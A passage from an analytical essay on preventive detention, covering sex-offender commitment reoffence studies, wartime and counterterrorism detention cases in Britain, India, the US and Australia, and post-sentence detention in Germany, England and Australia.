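The best check on SVP predictions comes from men whom officials considered committable but who were released anyway. In a 2007 report, the Washington State Institute for Public Policy, the state legislature's research agency, followed 135 such men. A review committee had recommended committing them, but prosecutors did not file petitions, and the men left prison in the 1990s. Within six years, 23% were convicted of a new felony sex offence.

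That is a high rate. For comparison, the Bureau of Justice Statistics found in 2019 that police in 30 states had arrested about 8% of released sex offenders for another rape or sexual assault within nine years. The Washington study found a higher rate even though it counted only convictions and followed the men for a shorter time, so the committee had evidently identified men who were much more dangerous than average. But about three in four of the men it recommended had no such conviction after six years. Some of them had probably offended without being caught, which would make the true number of false positives smaller. Prosecutors may also have filed petitions against only the most dangerous men, in which case the men whom Washington actually committed would have reoffended more often than those in the study.

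A California study avoids part of that difficulty because its subjects had already been held as sexually violent predators. Jesus Padilla, a psychologist at Atascadero State Hospital, tracked men who had left without completing treatment. Lave and Zimring (2018), in *Assessing the Real Risk of Sexually Violent Predators*, report that police arrested 6.5% of them for a new sex crime within 4.8 years. They also use internal memos and emails to describe how the state's mental health department stopped the research.

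The figure represents six of 93 men. In a group this small, the true arrest rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 13%, and some crimes don't lead to arrest. The courts and evaluators may also have released the safer men. Lave and Zimring attribute most of the difference between California and Washington to age, since the California men were older when they were released. That explanation fits the scoring of Static-99R and the record of the ageing *Baxstrom* patients, and it makes Minnesota's lack of regular reassessment harder to defend.

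## Executive detention and counterterrorism control orders

A Kansas jury must find a person dangerous before the state can commit him, and a federal judge must do the same before jailing a defendant as a threat to the public. During wars and after terrorist attacks, ministers and officials have often decided for themselves who is dangerous, and judges have had to determine how closely to review their reasons.

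### *Liversidge* and Lord Atkin's dissent

During the Second World War, Regulation 18B let Britain's Home Secretary detain anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" was of hostile origin or associations, if he thought it necessary to control that person. In May 1940 the Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, signed an order against Robert Liversidge, a businessman then serving in the Royal Air Force. Liversidge sued for false imprisonment and asked Anderson to state his reasons.

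In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1942), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by four to one that the Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, did not have to give his grounds for detaining Robert Liversidge. The majority read Defence Regulation 18B as requiring only that the Home Secretary honestly believed he had reasonable cause. They thought a court could not weigh confidential intelligence, and that a minister should answer to Parliament for such decisions.

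Lord Atkin dissented. In the law of arrest, "reasonable cause" had always meant real grounds that a judge could examine. He pointed out that having a broken ankle is different from thinking that you have one, and accused his colleagues of being "more executive minded than the executive". The regulation's history supports him. The first version required only that the Home Secretary be "satisfied" that detention was necessary. After MPs objected, the government changed this to "reasonable cause to believe" in November 1939. The majority in effect restored the wording that MPs had rejected. In a 1980 case, Lord Diplock said that the majority had been wrong, though perhaps excusably so in wartime.

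Atkin's reading would have required Anderson, the Home Secretary, to produce a reasonable ground for detaining someone. It might not have freed many people, since a judge would have asked only whether he had such a ground, not whether the detainee was really dangerous.

### India's constitutional exception

India wrote preventive detention into its constitution. Working during Partition and the fighting in Kashmir, the drafters kept a power that the British had used against Indian nationalists. Article 22, in force since 1950, gives an ordinary arrested person a lawyer and a hearing before a magistrate within 24 hours, but denies both to anyone held under a preventive detention law. It gives these detainees three other protections. The detaining authority must tell the detainee its grounds "as soon as may be", though it may withhold facts if disclosing them would harm the public interest.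 It must give him the earliest opportunity to make a representation (a written objection). And it generally cannot hold him for more than three months unless an advisory board of people qualified to be High Court judges finds sufficient cause for the detention. Parliament voted in 1978 to cut this limit to two months, but no government has brought that change into force.

The National Security Act of 1980 allows detention for up to twelve months on this basis, and the detainee has no right to a lawyer before the board. An official need only be "satisfied" that detention is necessary, which is almost the wording British MPs rejected in 1939. Indian judges have therefore tended to enforce the procedure strictly while hardly reviewing the prediction itself. In August 2026 the Supreme Court held that an order is illegal if the authority fails to tell the detainee that he may make a representation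 to it. *Preventive Detention* (Mittal, 2026) reports that this failure invalidates the order even if the detainee makes a representation anyway.

Two High Court rulings in April 2026 show how differently judges can treat the reasons for detention. Amritpal Singh, a Sikh separatist leader, had been in custody since 2023 under three successive orders, and had won a seat in the national parliament while in jail. The third order accused him of links to a killing, a hit list of fifteen people and a plan to buy weapons with drug money. The Punjab and Haryana High Court upheld it in a 15-page ruling. The judges spent barely two paragraphs on the allegations and called the order "immuned from the powers of judicial review".

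Eleven days later the High Court of Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh freed Mehraj Malik, a member of the regional assembly, after seven months in detention. Justice Mohd Yousuf Wani reviewed all 18 police cases in the file. Most of those still pending concerned election rules or protests, and he held that annoying public servants does not amount to public disorder. The government also wanted to play videos in which Malik had allegedly praised terrorists, but it had never given him copies. Wani ruled that this had denied Malik the chance to make an effective representation against his detention.

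The criminal lawyer Arjun Sheoran argues in Bar and Bench's *A tale of two detentions* (2026) that the law was the same in both cases and only the judges' willingness to apply it differed. That is largely persuasive, but Malik could point to a clear procedural failure, while Singh's lawyer had conceded that there was none in his case. Singh was left contesting the merits, where Indian courts defer most. The court also ruled just one day before the third order against him was a year old, so even a victory would have spared him little of that detention. In another case, the Kashmir court threw out an order almost two years after an official had signed it, and said he had taken less care than a traffic ticket requires (Dar, *PSA invoked routinely like traffic challan*).

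Officials also use these laws to hold people whom the criminal courts might release. In *Roshini Devi v. State of Telangana* (2026), India's Supreme Court quashed an order because it rested only on a fear that the detainee would reoffend on bail, with no material showing a threat to public order (Verdictum's *Mere Apprehension Of Repetition Of Offences On Grant Of Bail*). That autumn, the Kashmir court used similar reasoning to quash the detention of a man from Pulwama, because the grounds lacked specifics and did not explain why an ordinary investigation would be inadequate (Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir High Court Quashes PSA Detention of Pulwama Man*). In late November, the same court upheld a detention after officials had repeatedly tried milder preventive measures without success (LiveLaw's *Apprehension Not Imaginary* (2026)). The two Kashmir rulings are consistent if detention is a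 last resort, though the failure of milder measures is weak evidence of what someone will do next.

### Belmarsh

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British government wanted to remove foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not prosecute. It could not deport many of them, because the European Court of Human Rights had ruled in *Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (1996) that states may not send people to countries where they face a real risk of torture. Parliament therefore allowed the Home Secretary to detain indefinitely any foreigner whom he reasonably believed to be a risk to national security and reasonably suspected of being a terrorist. None of the grounds for detention in Article 5(1) of the European Convention on Human Rights covered this, so the government derogated from the article, formally suspending part of it. A state may do so in an emergency that threatens the life of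 the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires.

Nine detainees, most of them held in London's Belmarsh prison, challenged the law. In *A v. Home Secretary* (2004), the House of Lords ruled for them by eight to one. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency, but Lord Hoffmann did not. He thought that terrorists could kill many people without threatening the life of the nation, and that laws like this one threatened it more.

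Lord Bingham's leading opinion focused on the people the law did not detain. The government accepted that some British citizens posed a similar threat, but it managed that threat without detaining them indefinitely. It also let the foreign detainees leave for any country that would take them, and one had gone to France, where he was free. This was hard to reconcile with the claim that such men were too dangerous to release in Britain. Bingham concluded that the detention was disproportionate, because the government had not shown that it was strictly necessary, and discriminatory, because it depended on nationality rather than the threat a person posed.

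Relying on the discrimination argument alone would have been risky for the detainees, because Parliament could have responded by locking up British suspects as well. The proportionality argument blocks that response because it rests on evidence that the government could contain similar people without locking them up.

The Attorney General had argued that such judgements belonged to ministers and Parliament. Bingham replied that applying the law was the judges' own democratic function, a far less deferential position than the one taken in *Liversidge*. Because British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, the Lords could only quash the derogation and declare the law incompatible with the Convention. The government kept the remaining men in custody until Parliament replaced the law in March 2005.

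### Control orders and the 18-hour curfew

The replacement applied to both citizens and foreigners. The Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 allowed the Home Secretary to impose a control order, a set of restrictions on someone who had not been convicted. He had to have reasonable grounds to suspect the person of involvement in terrorism and to think the order necessary to protect the public. He normally needed a judge's permission first, and the High Court reviewed the order afterwards. Breaking a condition was a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. *Anti-Terrorism Control Orders* (Burton, 2014) describes the targets as people the government could not prosecute or deport, for legal or practical reasons.

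The Act also provided for harsher orders that amounted to a deprivation of liberty, but these required a new derogation and were never used. Ministers therefore had to keep each ordinary control order short of a deprivation of liberty, and *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. JJ* (2007) tested how severe the restrictions could be.

The six men in *JJ* had to stay in one-bedroom flats for 18 hours a day, wearing electronic tags. During the other six hours they could move only within a set urban area. The Home Office had to approve most visitors, and police could search the flats at any time. The government said these were restrictions on movement, which Article 5 does not cover. The Lords held by three to two that the men had been deprived of their liberty. Lord Bingham looked at how the men lived and found that the long curfew and lack of visitors left them practically in solitary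 confinement. Lord Hoffmann, dissenting, wanted to reserve the term "deprivation of liberty" for conditions close to imprisonment, because the right to liberty is so nearly absolute that a wide definition would stop the state from protecting people.

On the same day, the Lords allowed curfews of 12 and 14 hours in other cases. Lord Brown suggested 16 hours as the limit, and the Home Office treated that figure as a ceiling. Three years later, in *AP*, the Supreme Court (which had replaced the House of Lords as the highest court) considered more than the length of the curfew. It found that even a 16-hour curfew could be a deprivation of liberty when the government had also moved a man 150 miles from his family.

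### Evidence the suspect cannot see

Most of these cases depended on closed material, secret evidence that the government shows to the judge but not to the suspect. Parliament created a role for special advocates in 1997, after *Chahal*, to make up for his absence. The procedure works roughly like this:

1. The Home Secretary divides the case into an open part, which the suspect receives, and a closed part.
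2. The Attorney General appoints a security-cleared barrister as special advocate. This barrister can talk freely to the suspect before reading the closed part.
3. Afterwards the suspect can still send the advocate messages, but the advocate needs the judge's permission to discuss the case with him.
4. In a hearing without the suspect or his own lawyers, the advocate argues that more of the evidence should be open, and then attacks whatever remains secret.
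5. If the judge orders disclosure, the Home Secretary can refuse, but may then have to give up relying on that evidence.

A special advocate can notice that a report contradicts itself or that an informant had a motive to lie. But the suspect may be the only person who knows that he was at a wedding on the day in question, or that "the package" in an intercepted call was a birthday present, and the advocate cannot ask him without permission. Special advocates rarely request it, partly because the government's lawyers would see the question and might learn the defence's strategy. They are also unlikely to find witnesses who can rebut an intelligence assessment. In 2011 most of Britain's special advocates told the government that the procedure was inherently unfair.

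The European Court addressed the first of these problems in *A v. the United Kingdom* (2009), brought by men who had been detained under the 2001 law. It held that a special advocate can be enough only if the suspect knows the allegations well enough to give useful instructions. For example, a man accused of attending a certain training camp between certain dates can offer an alibi without learning who informed on him, but he can't if he is accused only of belonging to an extremist network. The government had told some of the men that they raised money for terrorists and had shown them evidence of the money, but had kept secret the evidence linking it to terrorism. The Court found that these men had not had a fair chance to challenge their detention.

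Four months later, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. AF (No 3)* (2009), nine judges in the House of Lords unanimously applied the rule to control orders. The government must give the suspect the gist of its case, in enough detail for him to instruct his advocate, however strong the secret evidence is. Lord Hoffmann thought the European Court's decision was wrong and feared it might destroy the control order system. He agreed only because he thought Britain had to follow it. The Home Secretary revoked orders, including AF's, rather than disclose more.

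The rule protects a suspect against mistakes about what he has done, but it helps much less against a prediction. An alibi cannot rebut a claim about future conduct, so when an official assesses that a man "would resume attack planning", the man can dispute little except the past events behind the assessment.

The U.S. Supreme Court had required something similar in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), from a different starting point. As Klein and Wittes explain, the traditional power to hold captured soldiers assumes that their allegiance obliges them to keep fighting, so nobody has to predict what a particular prisoner will do. When the war ends, so do the obligation and the reason for holding him. This assumption suits a uniformed army but fits irregular fighters poorly, because their captors may mistake a civilian for one of them and no government can end the conflict on their behalf.

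Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen, said he had gone to Afghanistan as a relief worker. An Afghan militia seized him there in 2001 and handed him to the Americans, who held him in military jails as an enemy combatant. The government's evidence in court was a short declaration by a Defense Department official with no first-hand knowledge of the capture. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four justices, accepted that Congress had authorised such detention for as long as the fighting in Afghanistan lasted. But she held that a citizen must receive notice of the factual basis for his classification and "a fair opportunity to rebut" it before a neutral decision-maker. Two more justices, who thought Congress had not authorised the detention, supported this result so that Hamdi could have a hearing.

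O'Connor would have let the government use hearsay and start with a presumption in its favour that Hamdi would have to rebut. This would have protected him much less than Salerno's bail hearing protected Salerno. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, thought the government had to prosecute an accused citizen for treason or another crime unless Congress suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine one's detention. Hamdi never had his hearing. A few months after the ruling, the government sent him to Saudi Arabia on condition that he give up his US citizenship.

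### Australian judges make the order

Australia adopted control orders in 2005 but gave the final decision to courts. Joseph "Jack" Thomas had trained at an al-Qaeda camp in Afghanistan in 2001. A jury convicted him in 2006 of receiving money from the group, but that August an appeals court quashed the conviction because his confession in Pakistan had not been voluntary. Nine days later a federal magistrate, Graham Mowbray, placed him under an interim control order. Thomas had to stay home from midnight to 5 a.m., avoid contact with Osama bin Laden and other listed people, and report to police three times a week.

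The statute allowed an order if a court found, on the balance of probabilities, either that the order would substantially help prevent a terrorist act or that the person had trained with a terrorist organisation. Each restriction also had to be reasonably necessary to protect the public. Thomas argued that this was a political judgement, which Australia's constitution does not allow federal courts to make. In *Thomas v. Mowbray* (2007), the High Court of Australia rejected his argument by five to two. Chief Justice Murray Gleeson noted that judges already restricted people based on predictions when they set bail, protected victims of domestic violence or bound someone over to keep the peace. Binding over developed from the sureties that Blackstone described.

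Justice Kenneth Hayne, dissenting, objected that the law gave judges no standard for deciding how much protection the public needed, or from what level of risk. The American bail statute has the same gap. Gleeson's comparison with violence orders works fairly well for a night curfew and regular visits to a police station. It is less convincing for tighter restrictions, since a violence order usually protects a known victim from a known person. Australia later let courts keep some convicted terrorists in prison after their sentences end.

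Thomas's case also resembled Justice Thurgood Marshall's hypothetical in *Salerno*, in which the state restrains a man after failing to prove his guilt. A jury acquitted Thomas of the terrorism charges at a retrial in 2008 and convicted him only of falsifying a passport.

### From suspicion to belief and back to belief

Britain replaced control orders in 2011 with terrorism prevention and investigation measures (TPIMs). At first, TPIMs had a higher threshold for being imposed, a two-year limit and milder restrictions, and the Home Secretary could no longer force a suspect to move to another town. Parliament has since changed the threshold twice.

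| Power | What the Home Secretary needed to show about involvement in terrorism | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Detention of foreigners, 2001 | Reasonable suspicion | None |
| Control order, 2005 | Reasonable suspicion | 12 months, renewable without limit |
| TPIM, 2011 | Reasonable belief | 2 years |
| TPIM, 2015 | More likely than not | 2 years |
| TPIM, 2021 | Reasonable belief | 5 years |

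A belief can be reasonable even if it is not more likely than not to be true. A High Court judge explained in 2012 that the belief could rest partly on assessments, and that the government did not have to prove that any particular act had more likely than not occurred. According to a UK government memorandum, the 2015 change required the Home Secretary to be satisfied on the balance of probabilities. After released terrorists carried out attacks in 2019 and 2020, ministers proposed returning to a standard of suspicion, but they accepted a standard of belief after opposition in the House of Lords.

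These tests all concern what the suspect has already done. The Home Secretary assesses future danger separately, when deciding whether restrictions are necessary to protect the public, and no version of the law has said how probable an attack must be. Raising the threshold in 2015 therefore reduced the risk of restraining someone who had never been involved in terrorism, but did little to protect someone who had been involved and had stopped.

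### Breaches, absconders and the reviewer's doubts

Ministers placed 52 people under control orders between 2005 and 2011. A minister told Parliament that most orders were short, but a few suspects spent more than four years under them (Hansard, 2016). A UK government paper counted seven absconders, one of whom later gave himself up. Most disappeared in 2006 and 2007. The Home Office then began moving suspects away from their associates, and nobody else absconded while control orders lasted. The 2011 Act ended forced relocation, and two of the first ten people under TPIMs vanished within two years. Parliament restored the power to relocate suspects in 2015. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the view that suspects find it harder to escape when they live far from old contacts.

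None of those ten could be prosecuted at that stage, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2013), a lawyer with access to secret material who reports on how the government uses these powers. The reviewer's explanation was that prosecutors could not reveal in open court what had come from sensitive informants or surveillance methods. He rejected the usual explanation, that British law keeps intercepted calls out of criminal trials.

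There is little direct evidence on whether ministers choose the right people. Breaches of TPIMs don't show much about this, because most prosecuted breaches involve phones, meetings or electronic devices, not violence. In 2017 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said it had about 3,000 active subjects of interest and about 20,000 former ones. Three of that year's attackers were on those lists. A test that identified all three while wrongly flagging just 1% of the rest would have flagged about 230 other people. Only a little over 1% of the people it flagged would have been attackers (its positive predictive value). This calculation may understate how well ministers choose, because it ignores plots that police stopped, and because ministers act on intelligence about individuals, not a general screening test. But it suggests why officials who restrict only a handful of people will sometimes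 miss an attacker, and why restricting hundreds would mostly burden people who were not about to attack anyone.

Recent governments have kept only a few terrorism prevention and investigation measures notices in force at a time. Three were in force at the end of February 2025, including one imposed that quarter (Hansard, *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures*, 2025). By 30 November there were two, and ministers had served no new ones in the previous three months (Home Office, *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (1 September 2025 to 30 November 2025)*, 2026). By comparison, Great Britain held 257 people in custody for terrorism-connected offences at the end of 2024 (UK government, *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2024*).

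The kind of people placed under TPIMs has changed more than the number. *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, by the current reviewer (Hall, 2026), describes four cases from December 2023 to March 2025, three of them involving recently released prisoners. One man, code-named TPD, had served a sentence for planning an attack and received a TPIM as soon as he left prison. In October 2025 a court jailed him for 15 months for four breaches. Another man, LXB, the first right-wing extremist under a TPIM, had received a two-year sentence in 2024 for breaches involving electronic devices.

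Hall sees this new use as unfair because the Home Secretary can take conduct for which a man has already served a sentence, relabel it "terrorism-related activity" and restrict him again. He suggests that a TPIM after a conviction might need to depend on new or separate activity. In practice, he says, officials often have signs of continuing danger, and the case for an order would be weak without them. He also worries that a man whom the state houses far from home and prevents from working will become passive, and may spend five years without rejoining ordinary society.

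Hall's account of the safeguards is troubling, even though the numbers are small. In 2016 a minister told MPs that no court had ever quashed a TPIM. Hall reports that the Home Office has since had to agree to the quashing of ABY's order because its officials had not told the Home Secretary important facts. She then made a second order. In three cases since 2011, the authorities refused a suspect legal aid for a court review because they thought the restrictions were not serious enough. The government has rejected Hall's advice to stop making TPIMs until it fixes this. He adds that British courts now only lightly question the facts behind an official assessment of national security risk. The government must still disclose the gist of its case and defend its reasons, so this is not a return to *Liversidge*, but a judge who seldom tests the facts may miss a mistake like the one in ABY's case.

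Parliament has meanwhile extended the model. The National Security Act 2023 created an equivalent of the TPIM for people suspected of working for hostile states. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included a "youth diversion order" that would let a court restrict a young person's contacts or internet use to reduce the risk of terrorism. Hall warns that governments can come to treat exceptional measures as normal and adopt them for general crime. This has not yet happened with the hostile-state orders, as ministers had imposed none by the end of April 2026, more than two years after the power came into force (Home Office's *State Threat Prevention and Investigation Measures* (2026)).

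## Detention after the sentence in Europe, Australia and New Zealand since 2003

In *Hendricks*, the US Supreme Court accepted that a state could keep a man locked up after his sentence without punishing him a second time. Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand also hold or restrict some people for longer than their crimes alone would justify, and prisoners there have also argued that this punishes them twice. Several courts disagreed with the US Supreme Court, often after examining the detainees' living conditions.

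### Germany's ten-year limit

German criminal law has two tracks. A court fixes a prison sentence according to the offender's guilt. If he is also likely to commit further serious crimes, it can add *Sicherungsverwahrung*, preventive detention that begins when the sentence ends. The Nazi government introduced this measure in 1933, and democratic parliaments have kept it.

The leading challenge came from a man known as M. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of M. v. Germany* (2009), he had spent only a couple of weeks outside prison since he became old enough to prosecute. In 1985, after a psychiatric hospital relaxed its restrictions on him, he robbed and tried to murder a woman who had volunteered to spend a day with him in town. A court sentenced him to five years and ordered preventive detention, which could then last no more than ten years for someone detained for the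 first time. His ten years would have ended in September 2001, but in 1998 parliament abolished the limit, even for people already in detention, and the courts kept him detained.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dismissed his complaint in 2004. The judges held that the constitution's ban on retrospective punishment covers only penalties for guilt, and that preventive detention is a measure against future danger.

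The European judges disagreed. They first found that M.'s detention after 2001 met none of the only permitted grounds for detention, which are listed in Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Detention after conviction covered M.'s first ten years, because the court that convicted him had ordered it. It did not cover the later years, because the 1986 order had meant ten years at most and only a later statute kept him in. The decisions of the judges who reviewed his detention did not meet this ground either, because those judges made no finding of guilt. Germany could not rely on the power to prevent an offence, because nobody could say where or when M. would attack, or whom. The Court added that a person held on that ground must be brought promptly to trial, and nobody can be tried for a crime he might commit later. Germany also could not rely on unsoundness of mind, because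 a German court had found that M. no longer had a serious mental disorder.

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the crime. The European Court of Human Rights decided for itself what counted as a penalty, since countries label similar measures differently. Belgium treated its form of preventive detention as a penalty and France did not, though France's Constitutional Council still refused to let it apply retrospectively.

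The European Court of Human Rights concluded that M.'s detention was a penalty, and that Germany had increased it after the crime. M. lived in a separate building of an ordinary prison. He could wear his own clothes and had a more comfortable cell, but the judges saw no substantial difference from serving a sentence. They found no special programme for making detainees less dangerous. Criminal courts imposed the detention after a conviction, it had no maximum length, and M.'s had already lasted more than three times as long as his prison sentence.

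Germany's best argument was that the two tracks keep punishment down, because judges who can detain the few most dangerous offenders separately can give everyone else short sentences. The Court did not answer this directly, but its ruling left most of the system in place. A state may still detain an offender for as long as he is dangerous, provided the law allowed it when he committed the crime and the sentencing court ordered it.

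### A "special sacrifice"

The Federal Constitutional Court reconsidered preventive detention in its *Headnotes to the judgment of the Second Senate of 4 May 2011* (2011), declaring all the main rules on it unconstitutional. It let them stay in force, under conditions, until May 2013 at the latest while parliament rewrote them. The judges still denied that preventive detention was a penalty under the German constitution. They reasoned that a person detained after serving his sentence makes a "special sacrifice" for other people's safety, based on a forecast that may be wrong. The state may therefore confine him, but it must otherwise restrict his freedom as little as possible.

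From this the judges derived a "distance requirement", meaning that preventive detention must differ clearly from prison. The new law had to meet seven demands:

- Detention must be a last resort, and any treatment the man needs must start early in his prison sentence.
- Experts must assess him thoroughly, at the latest when the detention begins, and draw up an individual plan. If standard therapy seems unpromising, they must devise something else.
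- Staff must encourage him to cooperate.
- He must live apart from prisoners, in conditions as close to normal life as security allows.
- He must get escorted trips, leave and other trials of freedom unless there is a compelling reason to refuse.
- He must have an enforceable right to treatment, and help in claiming it.
- A court must review the detention at least once a year.

Studies before the court suggested that about 79% of detainees in the existing system needed treatment but only about 30% received any. The demand for early treatment also addressed Justice Stephen Breyer's objection to Kansas's practice of evaluating sex offenders only as their sentences ended.

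The Federal Constitutional Court set a stricter test for men whose detention the state had extended or imposed retrospectively. The lower courts had to release each man by the end of 2011 unless specific facts showed a high risk of the most serious violent or sexual crimes and he had a mental disorder. The second condition brought the cases within the Convention's ground for detaining people of unsound mind. "Mental disorder" includes disorders too mild to reduce criminal responsibility, so it raises the same doubt as Kansas's "mental abnormality".

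In *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights accepted Germany's reformed system, within limits. Daniel Ilnseher had murdered a woman when he was 19, and a court ordered his preventive detention in 2012, thirteen years after his conviction. He lived in a new centre at Straubing, in a 15-square-metre room with a kitchen unit and its own bathroom, and staff offered him individual and group therapy. He refused the therapy at first, but the judges considered the centre's offer of suitable therapy sufficient.

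The European Court of Human Rights held that his detention was not a penalty, because its purpose was now to treat his mental disorder. But it also said that ordinary preventive detention, without that purpose, remains a penalty even in the new centres, despite their better rooms and larger staff.

Oddly, this means that two men may live on the same corridor under the same rules, though the state could have lengthened only the disordered man's detention after he committed his crime. According to a dissenting opinion at the European Court of Human Rights, the majority erased the independent meaning of "penalty". That criticism is fair if the word is meant to describe what happens to the detainee. The majority answered that treatment gives him a way out, but this is true only if he can benefit from it.

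Retrospective orders are now rare. Hanke (2025) explains that a court can still make one when a psychiatric hospital has to discharge an offender whose responsibility is no longer reduced but who remains dangerous. In total, Germany had 591 people in preventive detention in March 2017, fewer than Minnesota was holding in its sex offender programme.

### What the released men did

After the 2011 ruling, the tabloid *Bild* ran the headline "500 murderers and sex beasts await release". Researchers hoped that mass releases after the rulings would let them test the forecasts of dangerousness. *Rückwirkungsverbot und Sicherungsverwahrung* (Elz 2014), a study of the men affected by *M.*, reports that far fewer went free than expected.

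She cites a survey by Mandera from early 2013 that covered 59 of the released men. Police or prosecutors had investigated 18 of them for more than breaking their release conditions, and ten cases had ended in conviction. Three of the ten brought only fines, and the longest reported prison sentence was two and a half years, so these were probably not the catastrophic crimes people had feared. But most of the men had been out for less than three years, courts had reassessed many of them before release, and police watched some of them around the clock.

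Two of the cases Elz describes show how a forecast can persist without much evidence. In one, an expert said in 2009 that a man Elz calls B could not live independently, and a court thought he would reoffend almost at once. No supervised home would take him, so he rented a flat after his release. His landlord found out who he was and went to court to evict him. This caused a severe crisis, but B got through it with help and found another flat himself. A later expert who visited him there wrote that "one has to admit having been wrong".

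Another man, C, waited about fifteen years for a place in a supervised home. In 2009 an expert told the court that she saw a risk of simple violence, especially when he drank. She saw no risk of further sexual offences, except perhaps in extreme situations, which would not make them more probable overall. The court's written decision said that she saw a risk of sexual offences in extreme situations, leaving out her "perhaps" and her view of the overall probability, and the court kept him in detention. He left in 2011, aged 69, for a small old people's home, where he gave so little trouble that the owner agreed to take a second man like him.

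From 2004 a German federal law let courts impose preventive detention near the end of a sentence if new facts showed that a prisoner was dangerous, and some states had passed similar laws earlier. Judges read these laws strictly and refused many requests, often because the facts were not new. In a larger follow-up, *Risikofaktoren für gravierende Rückfalldelinquenz*, Alex (2015) traced 121 people who left prison between 2002 and 2009 although prisons or prosecutors had considered them highly dangerous, often with an expert's support, and checked their criminal records in 2012 or 2013.

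Courts had convicted 63 of the 121 people of some offence, but only 19 of serious violent or sexual crimes. If those who wanted to detain all 121 were predicting crimes of that kind, about 16% of their predictions were correct. Detaining the whole group would have meant holding more than five people who were not convicted of such a crime for each one who was. However, one of the 19 received a thirteen-year sentence for attempted murder and rape.

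Neither the diagnosis nor the expert's rating of dangerousness distinguished the 19 from the rest. The experts had recognised most of the dangerous men, but had also rated a great many others as dangerous. A serious criminal record was more useful for telling them apart. Alex looked at who had already met the formal conditions for ordinary preventive detention at the original trial. Those conditions depend mainly on earlier convictions and the length of sentences.

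| | Serious violent or sexual reoffence | None, or less serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the formal conditions | 17 | 57 | 74 |
| Did not | 2 | 45 | 47 |
| Total | 19 | 102 | 121 |

Even this rule would have been right about only 23% of the people it flagged, but of the 47 people it cleared, just two committed a serious crime. Alex concludes that there is no need for a power to detain people whose danger emerges only in prison, because the really dangerous ones had shown they were dangerous long before. His figures support that conclusion well, though 19 is a small number of cases.

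Not all 102 should be counted as errors by the courts. Alex and Feltes (2010) give the reasons for refusal in the first 77 cases. The judges found no new facts in 34, did not think the prisoner dangerous enough in 23, and gave both reasons in six. A court had therefore already doubted the forecast in at least 29 cases. Criminal records miss unreported crimes, so the true share was probably somewhat higher than 16%.

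### Indeterminate sentences in England and Wales

Britain avoided M.'s problem by putting the preventive part into the sentence. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 created imprisonment for public protection (IPP), which courts began to use in 2005. The judge set a minimum term, or tariff, to punish the crime. After that, the prisoner stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that the public no longer needed protection from him. At first judges had to presume that many offenders with an earlier violent or sexual conviction were dangerous, so they imposed IPP for some crimes that would otherwise have brought a year or two in prison. Officials had expected about 900 extra prisoners, but courts imposed more than 8,700 of these sentences before Parliament abolished them for new cases in 2012.

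A prisoner usually had to complete courses on anger, drink or sexual offending to persuade the Parole Board to release him. But the government had not provided enough places, and men with short tariffs were held in local prisons that did not run the courses. In *James, Wells and Lee v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of three of these men. One of them, Lee, had a nine-month tariff for damaging his former wife's flat.

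Their convictions gave the state a ground for detention that M.'s did not, because each sentence included an indefinite term from the start. But the Court found that their detention became arbitrary once the tariff had passed and they had no reasonable chance to take the courses. If the state holds a man only because of his risk, it must give him a real opportunity to reduce it. The House of Lords had ruled against the prisoners in 2009, although ministers had admitted failing in their duty to provide for them. The European ruling is better, because a prisoner who is never assessed or treated will look just as dangerous on paper each year, however dangerous he actually is.

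Parliament did not apply the abolition to people already serving the sentence, and 2,544 of them were in prison at the end of March 2025. Of these, 1,012 had never been released, almost all of them past their tariffs, and 1,532 had been released and recalled. People can be recalled without a new conviction, for missing appointments or losing a hostel place. Campaigners count about 90 suicides in prison among people serving the sentence. David Blunkett, the Home Secretary who introduced the sentence, has said he got it wrong.

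The Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 made it easier for released prisoners to finish the sentence. Supervision on licence used to last at least ten years. Now the Parole Board considers ending it after three, and if it does not, the licence ends automatically after two more years without a recall. The change does little for the thousand or so prisoners who have never been released. In 2022 a parliamentary committee proposed that courts resentence everyone serving the sentence. Both Conservative and Labour governments refused, arguing that some dangerous people would then go free without the Parole Board's approval. That may be true, but courts now give other people who commit the same crimes a fixed release date.

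### Australian judges and the purpose of detention

Australia has no national bill of rights, so prisoners have mostly challenged their detention under the separation of powers. Under a principle from *Lim*, a 1992 immigration case, the government generally may not detain anyone as a punishment, because only courts may punish, after finding guilt. There are exceptions for purposes such as quarantine and deportation.

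Robert Fardon finished a 14-year sentence for rape and other offences in 2003. Queensland had just passed a law that let its Supreme Court keep a sex offender in prison if "acceptable, cogent evidence" showed, to a high degree of probability, that he posed an unacceptable risk of a serious sexual offence. In *Fardon v. Attorney-General* (2004), the High Court of Australia upheld the law six to one. Most of the judges stressed that its purpose was to protect the public, and that a real court weighed the evidence and could refuse the order. Justice Michael Kirby dissented because Fardon was staying in the same prison under much the same regime, which Kirby considered a second punishment regardless of its label in the statute.

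The UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, agreed with Kirby in 2010. It found that imprisonment is penal by nature. It also found that Queensland had imposed a new term without a new conviction, using a civil procedure and a law passed after Fardon's crimes. The state, it said, had not shown that less drastic means would have failed to protect the public. The Committee's views do not bind Australian courts, and the government rejected them.

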